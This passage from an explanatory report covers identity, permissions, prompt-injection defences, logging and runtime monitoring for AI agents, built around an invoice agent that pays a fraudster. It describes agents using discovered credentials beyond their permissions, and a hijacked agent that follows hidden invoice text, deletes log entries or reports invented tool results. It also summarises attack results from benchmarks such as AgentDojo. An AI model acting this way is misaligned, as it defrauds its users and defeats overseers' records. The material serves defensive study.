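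A similar problem arises when employees run agents on laptops under their own user accounts. Developers often like this because it is convenient, but the agents can impersonate the employees, and the company has no central list of such agents.

Some teams instead give agents an API key, a fixed code that grants access to a service. NIST notes that such a key does not prove who is using it and usually allows broad access. People often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, where an agent or an intruder may find them. A short-lived token can have the same weakness if the agent also holds a refresh token, which it can exchange for new short-lived tokens. Thakker told Help Net Security that a refresh token stored beside a short-lived token is effectively a long-lived secret.

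Even an agent with its own credential can act on a permission it no longer has. Suppose the invoice agent checks its permissions at 8:00 a.m. and stores the result. At 10:00, the finance director freezes payments to a supplier after a fraud warning. At 10:05, the agent pays the supplier because it is still using the stored result. The customer support agent in the Five Eyes agencies' scenario fails in this way, and the attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

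Permissions can also become outdated over weeks or months. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group that works on digital identity, planned to extend its existing risk framework to agents but concluded that they needed a separate one. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* lists several risks that Kantara identified. An identity may remain active after its agent has gone, an unused credential may still work, and an agent's abilities may change while its authorisation stays the same. If the manufacturer replaces the invoice agent's model with a more capable one, permissions that suited the old model may be too broad for the new one.

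Checking every request delays each tool call, and if the policy decision point fails, every agent that depends on it must either stop or act without a check. The agencies prefer stopping, since they want systems to fail safe by default. A deployer could reduce these problems by briefly storing decisions about harmless actions, such as reading a public price list, while requiring a fresh decision for payments.

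### The confused deputy

A program with more authority than its user can become a "confused deputy", which uses its authority on behalf of someone who has no right to it. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a directory that also held billing records. A user without that permission named the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

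The invoice agent could make the same mistake. Suppose the agent has access to suppliers' bank details, but Ben, a sales trainee, does not. Ben asks the agent to list the accounts of the ten largest suppliers, and it complies. He gets them without stealing a password because the system checked only the agent's permission to read the accounts, not his.

Under Singapore's IMDA framework, an agent may not exceed the authority of the user it acts for, so it cannot read the accounts for Ben, who has no access to them himself. This rule emphasizes the *U* in Thakker's overlap.

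The rule gives less protection against prompt injection. If Ana opens a doctored invoice and hidden text tells the agent to change the supplier's bank account, the rule does not stop the change, because Ana is allowed to change bank accounts herself. When the agent runs for the business, there may be no individual user whose authority could limit it.

| Attempt | Would the user-authority rule stop it? | Another limit that could |
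|---|---|---|
| Ben asks for bank details he may not see | Yes, because Ben lacks access | A check on Ben's identity at the supplier database |
| Hidden text changes an account while the agent works for Ana | No, because Ana may change accounts | A token for this task that covers draft payments only |
| Hidden text changes an account while the agent sorts the post | No, because the agent is not acting for a particular user | No permission to change accounts while reading outside email |

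Permissions therefore have to match the task as well as the user. Ana needs to change bank details for some of her work, but the agent does not need that permission to prepare a €3,200 payment. This narrower version of least privilege would stop the hidden instruction from working even if nobody recognised it, but it is harder to administer because the company has to work out which permissions each task needs.

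South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* includes agents that work for several people at once among the use cases for robust authorisation. If an agent prepares a shared report for Ana and Ben, limiting it to data both may see protects the bank details but may make the report less useful to Ana. Giving it everything that either may see would let Ben read Ana's data. The company could have the agent produce separate versions, at greater cost.

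Credential proxies can create another confused deputy. A proxy is a program that sits between the agent and outside services and adds the password or key to each request, so the agent never sees the secret and can't leak it. But if the proxy adds credentials to any request the agent makes, a hijacked agent can still use them. Thakker also warns that a proxy that uses one credential for every agent makes the agents look alike in the logs, and that a password vault on the same machine as the agent gives little protection. He recommends giving the proxy its own limits, including a list of approved destinations.

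### NIST's ten tenets and the other frameworks

NIST's ten tenets, by Booth and three co-authors, cover business and consumer uses. Organisations are meant to apply them according to the risk of what an agent does. Biometric Update summarises their main requirements.

- *Identity.* Each agent has an accountable identity of its own, distinct from the people and systems it works for. Others can trace it back to whoever launched it.
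- *Access.* An agent has minimal access, for a limited time, and the organisation can revoke it.
- *Human involvement.* People take part when the stakes rise.
- *Separation.* The system keeps what the agent may do apart from what the agent decides to attempt.
- *Records.* The system records the agent's actions in a form that reveals tampering and that the agent cannot alter.

According to Biometric Update, stopping a confused deputy requires a combination of delegation, least privilege, policy separation and deterministic access decisions. One measure would not be enough against the doctored invoice. A record of delegation identifies the agent to the ledger as working for Ana, and least privilege limits the agent to drafting one payment for her request. Policy separation keeps the rules outside the model, where text in the invoice cannot change them. A deterministic access decision then refuses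 the hidden instruction however it is worded. Without least privilege, the other three measures could work correctly and still approve a fraudulent change, because Ana has the authority to make it.

The Five Eyes agencies want much the same result but give more technical instructions. Each agent should have its own cryptographic keys or certificates, and agents and services should authenticate each other whenever they communicate. The operator should keep a trusted registry that links each identity to its permitted roles, regularly compare it with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any agent or key that is not in it. This comparison would expose unregistered agents set up by employees and old identities whose agents no longer exist. The agencies also want agents to prove that they are running the expected code, and operators to prevent agents from changing their own privileges.

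Singapore's framework puts more weight on linking each agent to a person. *When AI Starts Acting*, a commentary by the consultancy Code Partners, highlights the framework's call for each agent to have a unique identifier that can be traced to a human supervisor. Together with the rule on user authority, this connects an agent's access to someone who can answer for it. But a company could meet both requirements and still leave a password in a configuration file. The agencies' advice on short-lived credentials is better suited to preventing that.

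The three approaches can be used together. A company could use the agencies' keys and registry to identify the agent, Singapore's rule to limit its authority to Ana's, and NIST's separation of policy from the model to keep that limit in place. A small firm with one agent that only reads public documents would gain little from using all three.

Current standards do not yet meet every tenet, and NIST's August post lists several gaps. Traditional access tokens often carry broad, fixed permissions, and newer specifications that would make them more precise are still evolving. The industry has not agreed on a standard way to deploy agents, although where an agent runs greatly affects how other systems can identify it. There may not yet be standards for how often an agent should ask a person for permission. Consumer agents pose a harder problem because the company receiving a request has little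 control over how the agent was set up.

The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that users and agents expect finer control than current identity systems can provide. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's work on digital identity, said that standards are normally much more mature when NIST begins this kind of project. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that he described an industry divided between those who want to adapt existing standards and a smaller group that wants to replace them. Existing standards already offer separate identities and short-lived tokens for the invoice agent's access to its ledger, but they are less complete for a long chain of agents that crosses several companies.

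### Identifiers inside and outside the organisation

The manufacturer controls the invoice agent, the identity service and the ledger, so it can decide which identifiers to issue and make its systems reject everything else. An internal identifier can include Ana's department, the agent's software version and the tools it may use, because the information stays within the company.

When the agent writes to a supplier or places an order on a website, the other party relies on an identifier it did not issue. It needs a way to confirm that the agent belongs to the manufacturer and has authority to place the order. The agent identifiers proposed by Chan and colleagues serve this purpose. Their concern about privacy applies here, because the supplier does not need to know Ana's name or the agent's internal permissions. Confirmation that the manufacturer accepts responsibility for orders of up to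 €5,000 would be enough.

These external identifiers are less developed. NIST notes that businesses may struggle to tell a consumer's agent from the consumer, especially if the agent has the consumer's password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group behind passkeys, which replace passwords, is exploring credentials that would link an agent to its user, but the work is at an early stage. NIST's February concept paper focused on agents in enterprise settings, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. NIST has since decided to consider consumer uses as well.

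Identifying an agent also doesn't establish what its user asked for. In a Biometric Update report, Dominic Forrest of iProov, a biometric identity company, raised the case of an agent that presents a valid passkey when nobody has verified what its user specifically intended. A shop might know that an agent belongs to a customer but not whether the customer wanted a €900 television. According to the same report, US legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules, while the law on delegation developed with human representatives in mind. In a dispute, a record that the customer authorised purchases of up to €100 would be more useful than the agent's name alone.

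A company can block one of its own agents by removing the agent's identity from its registry and refusing all further requests. It can't do that to someone else's agent, which may pose as a person to avoid restrictions. Kantara's John Fiske considers such misrepresentation one of the largest risks. External identifiers are therefore more useful for giving cooperative agents access to valuable services than for finding every hostile one.

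### Sandboxes and allow lists

Identity checks govern only requests to systems that enforce them. An agent with a terminal can also run code, read local files and look for weaknesses in the machine it is using. NIST warns that agents may exploit vulnerabilities or find forgotten credentials even when their formal permissions are narrow. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used working credentials they had discovered.

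A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the damage such behaviour can do. The deployer might run the agent in a container, which gives it access to only certain files, programs and network connections. If the invoice agent writes a program to compare prices, it can run the program inside the container on copies of the relevant files. The program cannot reach the payroll folder, because that folder is not in the container. The Five Eyes agencies also recommend separating high-risk agents from one another and preventing them from changing logs.

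A sandbox protects only what lies outside it. If the deployer puts a bank credential inside the container, a hijacked agent can use it. A permitted network connection may also carry data out, so the deployer needs to control which destinations the agent can reach as well as which programs it can run.

An allow list names the tools, commands or destinations that an agent may use and blocks everything else. A deny list names what the agent may not use and permits the rest. A deny list is easier to start with, and Thakker told Help Net Security that a short list of absolute prohibitions is a reasonable first step for a new team. But whoever writes a deny list has to foresee each dangerous action. A coding agent barred from using one deletion command may delete the same files with another command or with a program it writes.

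An outdated allow list may include a tool the agent no longer needs, and a list that is too short will interrupt legitimate work. Listing tools by name is not enough, since attackers can publish malicious tools with familiar names, so the agencies advise listing approved versions and checking them regularly. Thakker also discusses data leaking through web addresses. An agent allowed to open any website could put a supplier's account number into the address of a page that an attacker controls, and the attacker would read it from the incoming request. An allow list of websites would block the request if the list excluded the attacker's site.

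Separating permission to propose a change from permission to make it can preserve much of an agent's usefulness. In Thakker's example, an agent that manages computing infrastructure may propose a change and test what it would do, but the change must pass the same review as an engineer's proposal before it is applied. The invoice agent could likewise draft a change of bank details and leave the update to a process that includes a phone call to the supplier.

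### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Some combinations of permissions are more dangerous than their individual parts. *Agents Rule of Two*, which Meta published in October 2025, offers a simple way to find them. It considers three properties of an agent during a session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs, such as email from outsiders.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change the state of a system or communicate externally.

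Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session unless a person supervises it or another reliable check validates its actions. The rule is meant to guard against prompt injection. An attacker needs a way to get instructions to the agent, something valuable for the agent to reach, and a way to cause an effect or receive the data. Removing any one of these interrupts the attack even if the model follows the hidden instructions.

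The invoice agent has all three properties if it reads suppliers' emails (A), sees their bank details (B) and sends payments (C). The manufacturer could remove C by letting the agent only prepare a report for Ana. It could remove B by giving the agent just the invoice and purchase order, without bank details or access to the ledger. Or it could remove A by accepting invoices only from a trusted source, though a supplier whose own systems had been hacked could still send a malicious invoice.

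Splitting the work between two sessions helps only if untrustworthy input can't pass from one to the other. Suppose one session reads the email and stores a summary, and another uses the summary to make a payment. If the hidden instruction survives in the summary, it reaches the second session. To prevent this, the first session would need to pass on a restricted form, with fields for an amount and an invoice number, and the second would have to take the bank account from an independently verified record.

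An agent with only two of the properties can still do serious harm. An agent with B and C might pay the wrong supplier by mistake, with no attacker involved. An agent with A and C might follow an outsider's instruction to send abusive messages, even without access to private data. Meta's rule is best understood as a minimum test for prompt injection, and the two remaining properties still need least privilege.

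### Controlled tests on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark for measuring prompt injection and defences against it. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. The tasks take place in simulated workplace, messaging, banking and travel systems. In a banking test, for example, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill, while a file the agent reads contains an instruction to send money to an attacker. Researchers check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

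The researchers tested a simple form of least privilege. Before reading any outside data, the model chose the tools it needed for the user's task, and the system withheld the rest. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, this reduced successful attacks from more than half of cases to fewer than one in ten, without reducing the share of ordinary tasks completed. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack. For example, an agent that needs a payment tool to pay a genuine bill can use the same tool to pay a thief. The filter also works poorly when the agent has to read outside data before it can know which tools it needs.

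*Progent*, which Shi, He and colleagues released in 2025, adds rules about the contents of each tool call. For example, a rule can permit the payment tool only for certain recipients. Ordinary software outside the model enforces the rules. In the first version of their paper, the researchers reported that Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 41.2% to 2.2% while largely preserving the agent's usefulness. The result supports limits more precise than a list of permitted tools. However, someone has to write suitable rules. The researchers also used a language model to generate them, which saves labour, but a mistake by the model can leave a gap or block legitimate work.

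*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that also restricts the flow of information. One model reads the user's request and writes a program to carry it out, but it never sees the contents of emails or files. A second model extracts information from those sources and has no access to tools. As the program runs, the system tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the company's policies before each tool call.

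To handle the doctored invoice, the first model might write a program that extracts the amount and prepares a payment. The hidden text cannot add a step to change the bank account, because the model that writes the steps never reads that text. If the program used an account number from the invoice, the system would have a record that the number came from an outsider, and a policy could block the payment.

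CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with what its designers call provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The guarantee covers the paths and policies that the system enforces. It does not ensure that the extracted information is true, so an invoice could still give a false amount, and a summary of a misleading email could still mislead Ana. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, as the agent used without it.

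These results are controlled measurements on agents, the most direct grade of evidence, and they support restricting tools, recipients and data flows. They don't provide a ranking, because the models and settings differed. The models are also old now. If a newer model resisted more injected instructions on its own, an access limit would prevent fewer attacks, but the limit would still matter when the model failed.

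The choice of attack can greatly affect test results. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, used AgentDojo to test an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases, while a new attack by the institute's testers succeeded in 81%. Trying attacks 25 times raised their average success rate from 57% to 80%. A defence that depends on a model recognising malicious wording may therefore look much better on a fixed set of attacks than against a persistent opponent. A hard limit on recipients does not depend on wording, but attackers can still look for errors in the list or ways around the system that enforces it.

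AgentDojo also leaves out many problems of running agents in a company. Its tasks are short, and its simulated systems are much smaller than a real company's network. It doesn't measure how much work it takes staff to write permissions, or how often they make them too broad after complaints that an agent can't do its job. It also doesn't test whether separate identities, registries or short-lived credentials reduce harm. The case for those measures rests mainly on experience with conventional software, where NIST says that lost and misused long-lived tokens have caused many serious security incidents. That experience applies well to stolen credentials, because a thief can use a copied token the same way whether it came from an agent or another program, but it applies less well to prompt injection, where the agent itself presents a valid credential.

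## Activity logs and what they can explain

When a hijacked agent makes a payment with a valid credential, the payment passes the access check. An investigator has to use the activity log instead, but finding the cause of a failure in a log is often hard for both people and language models.

### A log of one payment

Suppose the invoice agent prepares Ana's €3,200 payment, her manager approves it, and the money goes to a fraudster. The log might contain these entries.

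| Field | Example entry | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Ana asked for payment of invoice 2291 | Whether the agent did what she asked |
| Time | 10:04:12, from the company's central clock | The order of events in different systems |
| Identity | Invoice agent, acting for Ana | Whose authority the agent used |
| Model version | Exact versions of the model, instructions and tools | Whether a recent change preceded the failure |
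| Source read | Invoice file, with a fingerprint of its contents | Where the payment details could have come from |
| Tool call and arguments | Draft payment of €3,200 to the account ending 4417 | What the agent requested |
| Result | Ledger created draft payment 7730 | Whether the request succeeded |
| Approval | Manager approved at 10:09; screen displayed supplier and amount | Who consented, and to what |

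The supplier's account in the ledger ends in 9052, but the tool call used one ending in 4417. That number appears in the invoice, so the agent probably copied it from there. The manager's approval screen showed the supplier's name and the amount but not the account number, so she couldn't have noticed the change. The manufacturer can now have the agent take account numbers only from the ledger and show them on the approval screen.

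A log that recorded only "payment tool called, success" would not be enough for either repair. The source field also needs a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, as well as a link, because someone may replace the file later. If the invoice on the server no longer matches the recorded hash, the investigator knows it is not the one the agent read.

What a log should record depends on its purpose. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a detailed format for developers who want to find faults. It includes the system's design, each agent's tools and instructions, everything an agent received at each step, its output, and the inputs, outputs and status of its tool calls. It has no field for human approval or for the person whose authority the agent used. A developer can often repair an agent without that information, but an employer needs it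 to establish who authorised a payment.

### Traces across several agents

Logs are harder to follow when several agents share a job. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, separate agents for planning, retrieving information and carrying out tasks work together to approve payments. Each agent makes only part of the decision, and when a payment goes wrong, the fragmented logs obscure which part caused the error.

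A trace joins these fragments. When Ana makes her request, the system creates a trace identifier and attaches it to every later message and tool call. Each step, called a span, gets its own identifier and records the identifier of the step that started it. If a coordinating agent asks one agent to read the invoice and another to draft the payment, both spans point back to the coordinator's. An investigator can start at the ledger entry and follow the links back to Ana's request.

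These links show which step started which, but not where a piece of information came from. The coordinator passed the account number from the agent that read the invoice to the agent that drafted the payment, although neither agent started the other. To trace the number, the investigator also needs each step's inputs and outputs.

A trace breaks wherever a component fails to pass on the identifier. The Five Eyes agencies warn that tools may operate outside what a company monitors. A tool's provider, as Chan and colleagues note, sees only the part of an agent's activity that involves its own service, so a bank, for example, has the payment order but no record of the invoice.

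Common formats make it easier to join records from different products. OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard for traces and other operating data, and IMDA suggests that deployers consider it for agents. Its conventions for naming recorded fields covered agent operations in 2025, such as invoking an agent and executing a tool, but the project still labelled these conventions as in development, so the names could change. They left out the text of prompts and responses unless a team switched it on. Other conventions include OpenInference, a derivative of OpenTelemetry designed for AI applications, which *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) used to collect its traces. A company whose products follow different conventions has to translate the field names before it can search all its traces together.

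### How much to record

The Five Eyes agencies want comprehensive logs by default, covering prompts, tool calls, memory, decisions, changes in privileges and the agent's internal reasoning. One reason is that a monitor can then compare what an agent said it would do with what it did.

IMDA tells deployers to decide first what they want the logs for, such as intervening while the agent runs, debugging it later, or checking how components work together. They should then prioritize logging high-risk activities, such as changes to database records and financial transactions. Under this advice, the manufacturer might record every detail of a payment but only the time and result when the agent looks up a public price list.

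Singapore's approach is cheaper, but a company can easily apply it too narrowly. The fraud began when the agent read an email, which seems harmless compared with making a payment. If the manufacturer kept full details only for the payment, it would lose the entry showing where the account number came from. The log for a high-risk action therefore also needs to cover the steps that supplied its inputs.

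The frameworks agree more about reasoning, since IMDA also recommends monitoring an agent's reasoning to find the source of a failure. Singapore's government and Google tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance, and found that it often included personal details the application did not need. The testers had recorded the agent's reasoning at each step, so they could see that it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes assumed it had to include everything it received. This suggested giving the agent more specific instructions, though the case study does not report whether they solved the problem.

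Recorded reasoning can suggest where to look, but it does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, as OpenAI's 2023 white paper cautioned. If the invoice agent wrote that it had checked the account against the ledger, the investigator should look for a matching request to the ledger before believing it.

### Protecting the log from the agent

An agent that can write to its own log can also damage it, either by mistake or because an attacker tells it to. A hijacked invoice agent could delete the entry for the doctored invoice, so that the log shows only an ordinary payment. The Five Eyes agencies want agents barred from changing logs and want a person to approve any request to delete log entries. IMDA asks deployers to ensure that nobody can delete the records of problematic runs.

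Logging an agent's activity without giving it write access to the log requires a separate program that runs between the agent and the model and tools it uses. The program copies each request and response to a store that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. Chen and colleagues collected their records this way without having to modify the agents.

The company can also make tampering visible by chaining the entries. Each entry *eᵢ* gets a fingerprint *hᵢ* = *H*(*eᵢ*, *hᵢ₋₁*), where *H* is the fingerprint function and *hᵢ₋₁* is the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone alters entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches, and correcting that fingerprint breaks the match at entry 41. An intruder who controls the whole store could recalculate the entire chain, so the company should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a separate system.

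Even an intact log may contain false statements if it relies on what the agent reported. Deshpande and colleagues list invented tool results among known agent errors. The invoice agent might report a completed payment when the bank had rejected it, or when the agent had never contacted the bank. The bank creates its own record when it processes the request, and the agent cannot edit it. If the log and the bank's record disagree about whether the money moved or where it went, the bank's record is the stronger evidence.

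However, the bank cannot explain why the agent chose the account, so the manufacturer needs both records and a shared payment reference that links them. The Five Eyes agencies recommend using several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs. The argument for this is based on experience with conventional accounting and security, where auditors already compare a company's books with its bank statements.

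A protected log also preserves the hidden instruction in the stored invoice. A language model investigating the payment could follow that instruction, so the manufacturer should not give the model any tools that can change anything.

### Volume and privacy

Detailed logs are long. The traces that Deshpande and colleagues collected averaged about 287,000 tokens for research questions and 617,000 for software repairs, and the longest had 7.5 million. The Five Eyes agencies warn that much of the material in such logs is repetitive or irrelevant to oversight, which makes the useful parts harder to find.

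Much of the repetition arises because an agent often receives the whole task history again at every step. If each of *n* steps adds *k* tokens and the log stores the full input each time, it stores about *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. For 50 steps of 1,000 tokens, that is 1,275,000 tokens. Storing each piece of text once and referring to it by its fingerprint afterwards reduces this to about 50,000 tokens plus the references, and an investigator can still reconstruct every input. This is one way to follow the agencies' advice to save storage without losing critical information.

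Reading only a sample of runs saves staff time and can show what usually goes wrong, but a small sample is likely to miss rare failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 6 broad categories, 11 narrower ones and 26 specific types. Random samples of 50 runs found all the broad and narrower categories and about 81% of the specific types. Samples of 500 found 95% of the specific types, and even samples of 2,000 missed some. A sample also won't help Ana's manager if it leaves out her payment, so a company that reviews only a sample should still store the records of every payment.

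Detailed logging is harder to reconcile with privacy. The log of Ana's request contains her name, a supplier's bank account and perhaps the rest of an email conversation. According to IMDA, agents that share context with one another are more likely to log sensitive data unintentionally. Chan and colleagues observe that some deployers may decide not to store inputs at all, to protect privacy. An investigator may then be unable to explain what the agent did.

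The manufacturer has several ways to keep the explanation while exposing less data. It can put reference codes in the main log and keep the sensitive text in an encrypted store, which investigators open only for a specific incident. It can delete the text sooner than the record of the action. It can replace an account number with a fingerprint computed from it, which is enough to check whether two steps used the same account. An ordinary fingerprint gives weak protection because someone could calculate the fingerprints of all plausible account numbers and look for a match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this.

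### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires some logging, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include safety components of some regulated products, and systems for listed uses such as recruitment and assessing people's creditworthiness. The invoice agent would probably be exempt because paying suppliers is not a listed use, but the rules would cover an agent that ranked job applicants for the same manufacturer.

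Three articles divide the work:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.
- Article 19 requires the provider, which is broadly the company that develops the system and supplies it under its own name, to keep the logs under its control.
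- Article 26 requires the deployer to keep the logs under its own control.

Both the provider and the deployer must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. If a vendor stores all the logs of a rented recruitment agent, most of the duty falls on the vendor. A manufacturer that built the agent for its own use would have the duties of both provider and deployer.

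These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

The Act requires less than the Five Eyes agencies ask for. Article 12 specifies particular fields, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification, and it does not require a record of a model's reasoning. A company could keep its logs for the six-month minimum and still have deleted the relevant one by the time it discovered a failure.

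### Finding the cause of a failure

Logs are supposed to let people work out why something went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this. Their Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm generated all of the systems except Magentic-One, a hand-built, general-purpose team of five agents. Most of the tasks were questions that required web research.

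The researchers looked for the "decisive error" in each failed run. An agent's mistake is decisive if the run would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step and the later steps followed from the correction. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest counts. Three experts identified these errors by studying the logs, which took them about 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgements and settled those cases by discussion.

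Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of using OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the error in each log. The model read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time, or repeatedly chose which half contained the error. Reading the whole log worked best for naming the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Reading step by step worked best for finding the exact step, but was right only 14.2% of the time. Random guessing in the study averages about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step, so the best method for finding the step beat guessing by only about two percentage points.

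Accuracy fell as logs grew longer, and for logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to zero accuracy at finding the exact step of the error. Finding the approximate location was easier: on Magentic-One's logs, the model that read the whole log came within five steps of the error 43% of the time, which could save a human investigator some reading.

The results are poor partly because the Who&When logs mainly record what agents produced and omit much of what they received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of Who&When cases, developers could not reliably identify the cause of the failure from such logs. They built a benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failures in three systems and varied how much of the record they gave a model. With only the agents' outputs, the model correctly identified the component that caused the failure in 54% of cases and the step in 17%.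 With the full record, the figures rose to 65.9% and 30.3%. Letting the model re-run parts of the task to test possible causes raised its accuracy on the step to 33.3%.

This is the most direct evidence on what a log should contain, because the failures stayed the same while the logs changed. It supports recording inputs, even though they are the bulkiest and most sensitive part of a log. In these tests, the model knew the correct answer to each task. When it was not given the answer, its accuracy with the full record fell to 59.1% for the component and 26.1% for the step. This drop matters for agents whose mistakes are hard to recognise. In the diverted payment case, the manufacturer would at least know the correct account.

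Newer methods do better by narrowing the search. *FALAT* (2026) follows the dependencies between steps, and *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) filters out irrelevant steps before a model looks for the cause.

| Study | Material | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 184 failures, mainly outputs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | 220 failures, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
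| Chen and colleagues | The same failures, full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| *FALAT* | Algorithm-generated runs | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| *FALAT* | Runs of hand-built systems | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* | Two sets of runs combined | 72.3% | 50.0% |

The settings differ, so the table does not rank the methods, but even the best-scoring method misses the exact step half the time. Using a more capable model does not reliably solve this problem. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) tested open and commercial models on Who&When and found that all of them still struggled to find the step. On the hand-built system's logs, the commercial models were only modestly better than much smaller open ones.

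### Faults that are not causes

Deshpande and colleagues set the broader task of finding and classifying every error in a trace. Four people with software debugging experience labelled 841 errors in 148 traces, taking 30 to 40 minutes per trace. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a joint accuracy on location and type of 18% for research questions and 5% for software repairs. Three of the eight models could not fit the software traces into their input. Models available in late 2026 may do better, but the test shows that a complete log can be too long for the model meant to read it.

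Finding an error doesn't establish that it caused the failure. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) introduces MAST, a classification of 14 ways in which multi-agent systems go wrong, such as failing to ask for clarification, stopping too early and approving incorrect work. The researchers developed it by closely studying 150 traces, then applied it to more than 1,600 traces from seven software frameworks. Annotators agreed closely on which faults were present, with a kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

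Some of those faults are common in runs that succeed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own agents and found that those running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. Repetition may be part of exploring a problem. An investigator who found the invoice agent checking the same order three times might mistakenly blame the repetition for a wrong payment. Comparing the failed run with successful ones would reduce this risk, which is a reason to keep some logs of ordinary work.

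Conversely, some failures leave no visible fault. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that failed runs often finished without any error message. The diverted payment would also produce no error message, since every tool call succeeded. In the same study, several models judged the causes of failures from the same final response and correct answer, and they sometimes disagreed.

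### What a log establishes about responsibility

The tests suggest that logs provide only partial accountability. Good records can establish what an agent requested, what the receiving system did and who approved it. They are less reliable for identifying which step caused a failure. If the manufacturer asks a model to identify that step, it should treat the answer as a lead for a person to check.

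Models are more useful for finding patterns across many failures than for diagnosing a single one. Zhang and colleagues' three methods were often wrong about individual runs of Magentic-One, but all three correctly identified its web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of decisive errors. This finding would help a company decide which agent to repair first, but it would be a poor basis for deciding who should pay for a particular loss.

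Experts also disagree about causes. When they first labelled failures for TraceElephant, before any discussion, their agreement was 0.72 on which component was responsible and 0.64 on which step, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The failures in these studies were mostly wrong answers and faulty software repairs. A fraudster who tried to hide the source of a payment could make an investigation even harder.

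The answer can even depend on how a cause is defined. Suppose one agent copies the fraudster's account number from the invoice, and a second agent, which is supposed to compare it with the ledger, lets it through. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, the first agent is responsible because it made the earliest error whose correction would have prevented the loss. Chen and colleagues' definition would assign responsibility to the second agent, because the system could still have recovered until the check failed. If different vendors supplied the two agents, the choice of definition could determine which vendor the manufacturer blamed.

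Under both definitions, the failure also lies in a component of the system, so neither would cover the manager who approved the payment or whoever left the account number off her screen. The Five Eyes agencies recommend using Causal Analysis using System Theory to look for an incident's causes across the whole system, which would include the design of the approval process.

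## Monitoring agents while they run

An investigator reads the log of the diverted €3,200 after the money has gone, whereas runtime monitoring checks an agent's behaviour while it works, so that a person or a program can step in before the loss occurs or grows. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published in September 2025, argues for automated systems that follow an agent's behaviour in real time, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or call in a person. Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, and the report's 13 authors include staff from OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub.

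### From event to response

Suppose the invoice agent drafts the payment to the fraudster's account ending in 4417. The monitor first needs a signal, which here is a copy of the tool call with the amount, supplier and account number. A detector then checks the signal against a rule or the agent's usual behaviour, or has a second model judge it. If the result crosses a threshold, the detector raises an alert, which should include the evidence and a level of urgency. The system then responds by pausing the payment or queuing the alert for a clerk to review.

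A weakness at any stage undermines the later ones. If the copied tool call leaves out the account number, no detector can spot the change. Partnership on AI later published *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, which found that software frameworks for building agents do not consistently generate the records companies need for monitoring.

Slow alerts also make monitoring less effective. If an agent makes a tool call every two seconds and an alert takes ten minutes to reach someone, the agent makes 300 more calls before that person can respond. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can outpace human monitoring, which is a reason to have software pause an agent without waiting for a person.

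A deployer can hold each tool call until the monitor has checked it, or let the call run during the check. Holding calls can prevent harm, but it slows every call, and each false alarm interrupts legitimate work. Letting calls run causes less disruption, but the monitor can then only limit further damage. The manufacturer might hold payments until they are checked and let price lookups run during the check.

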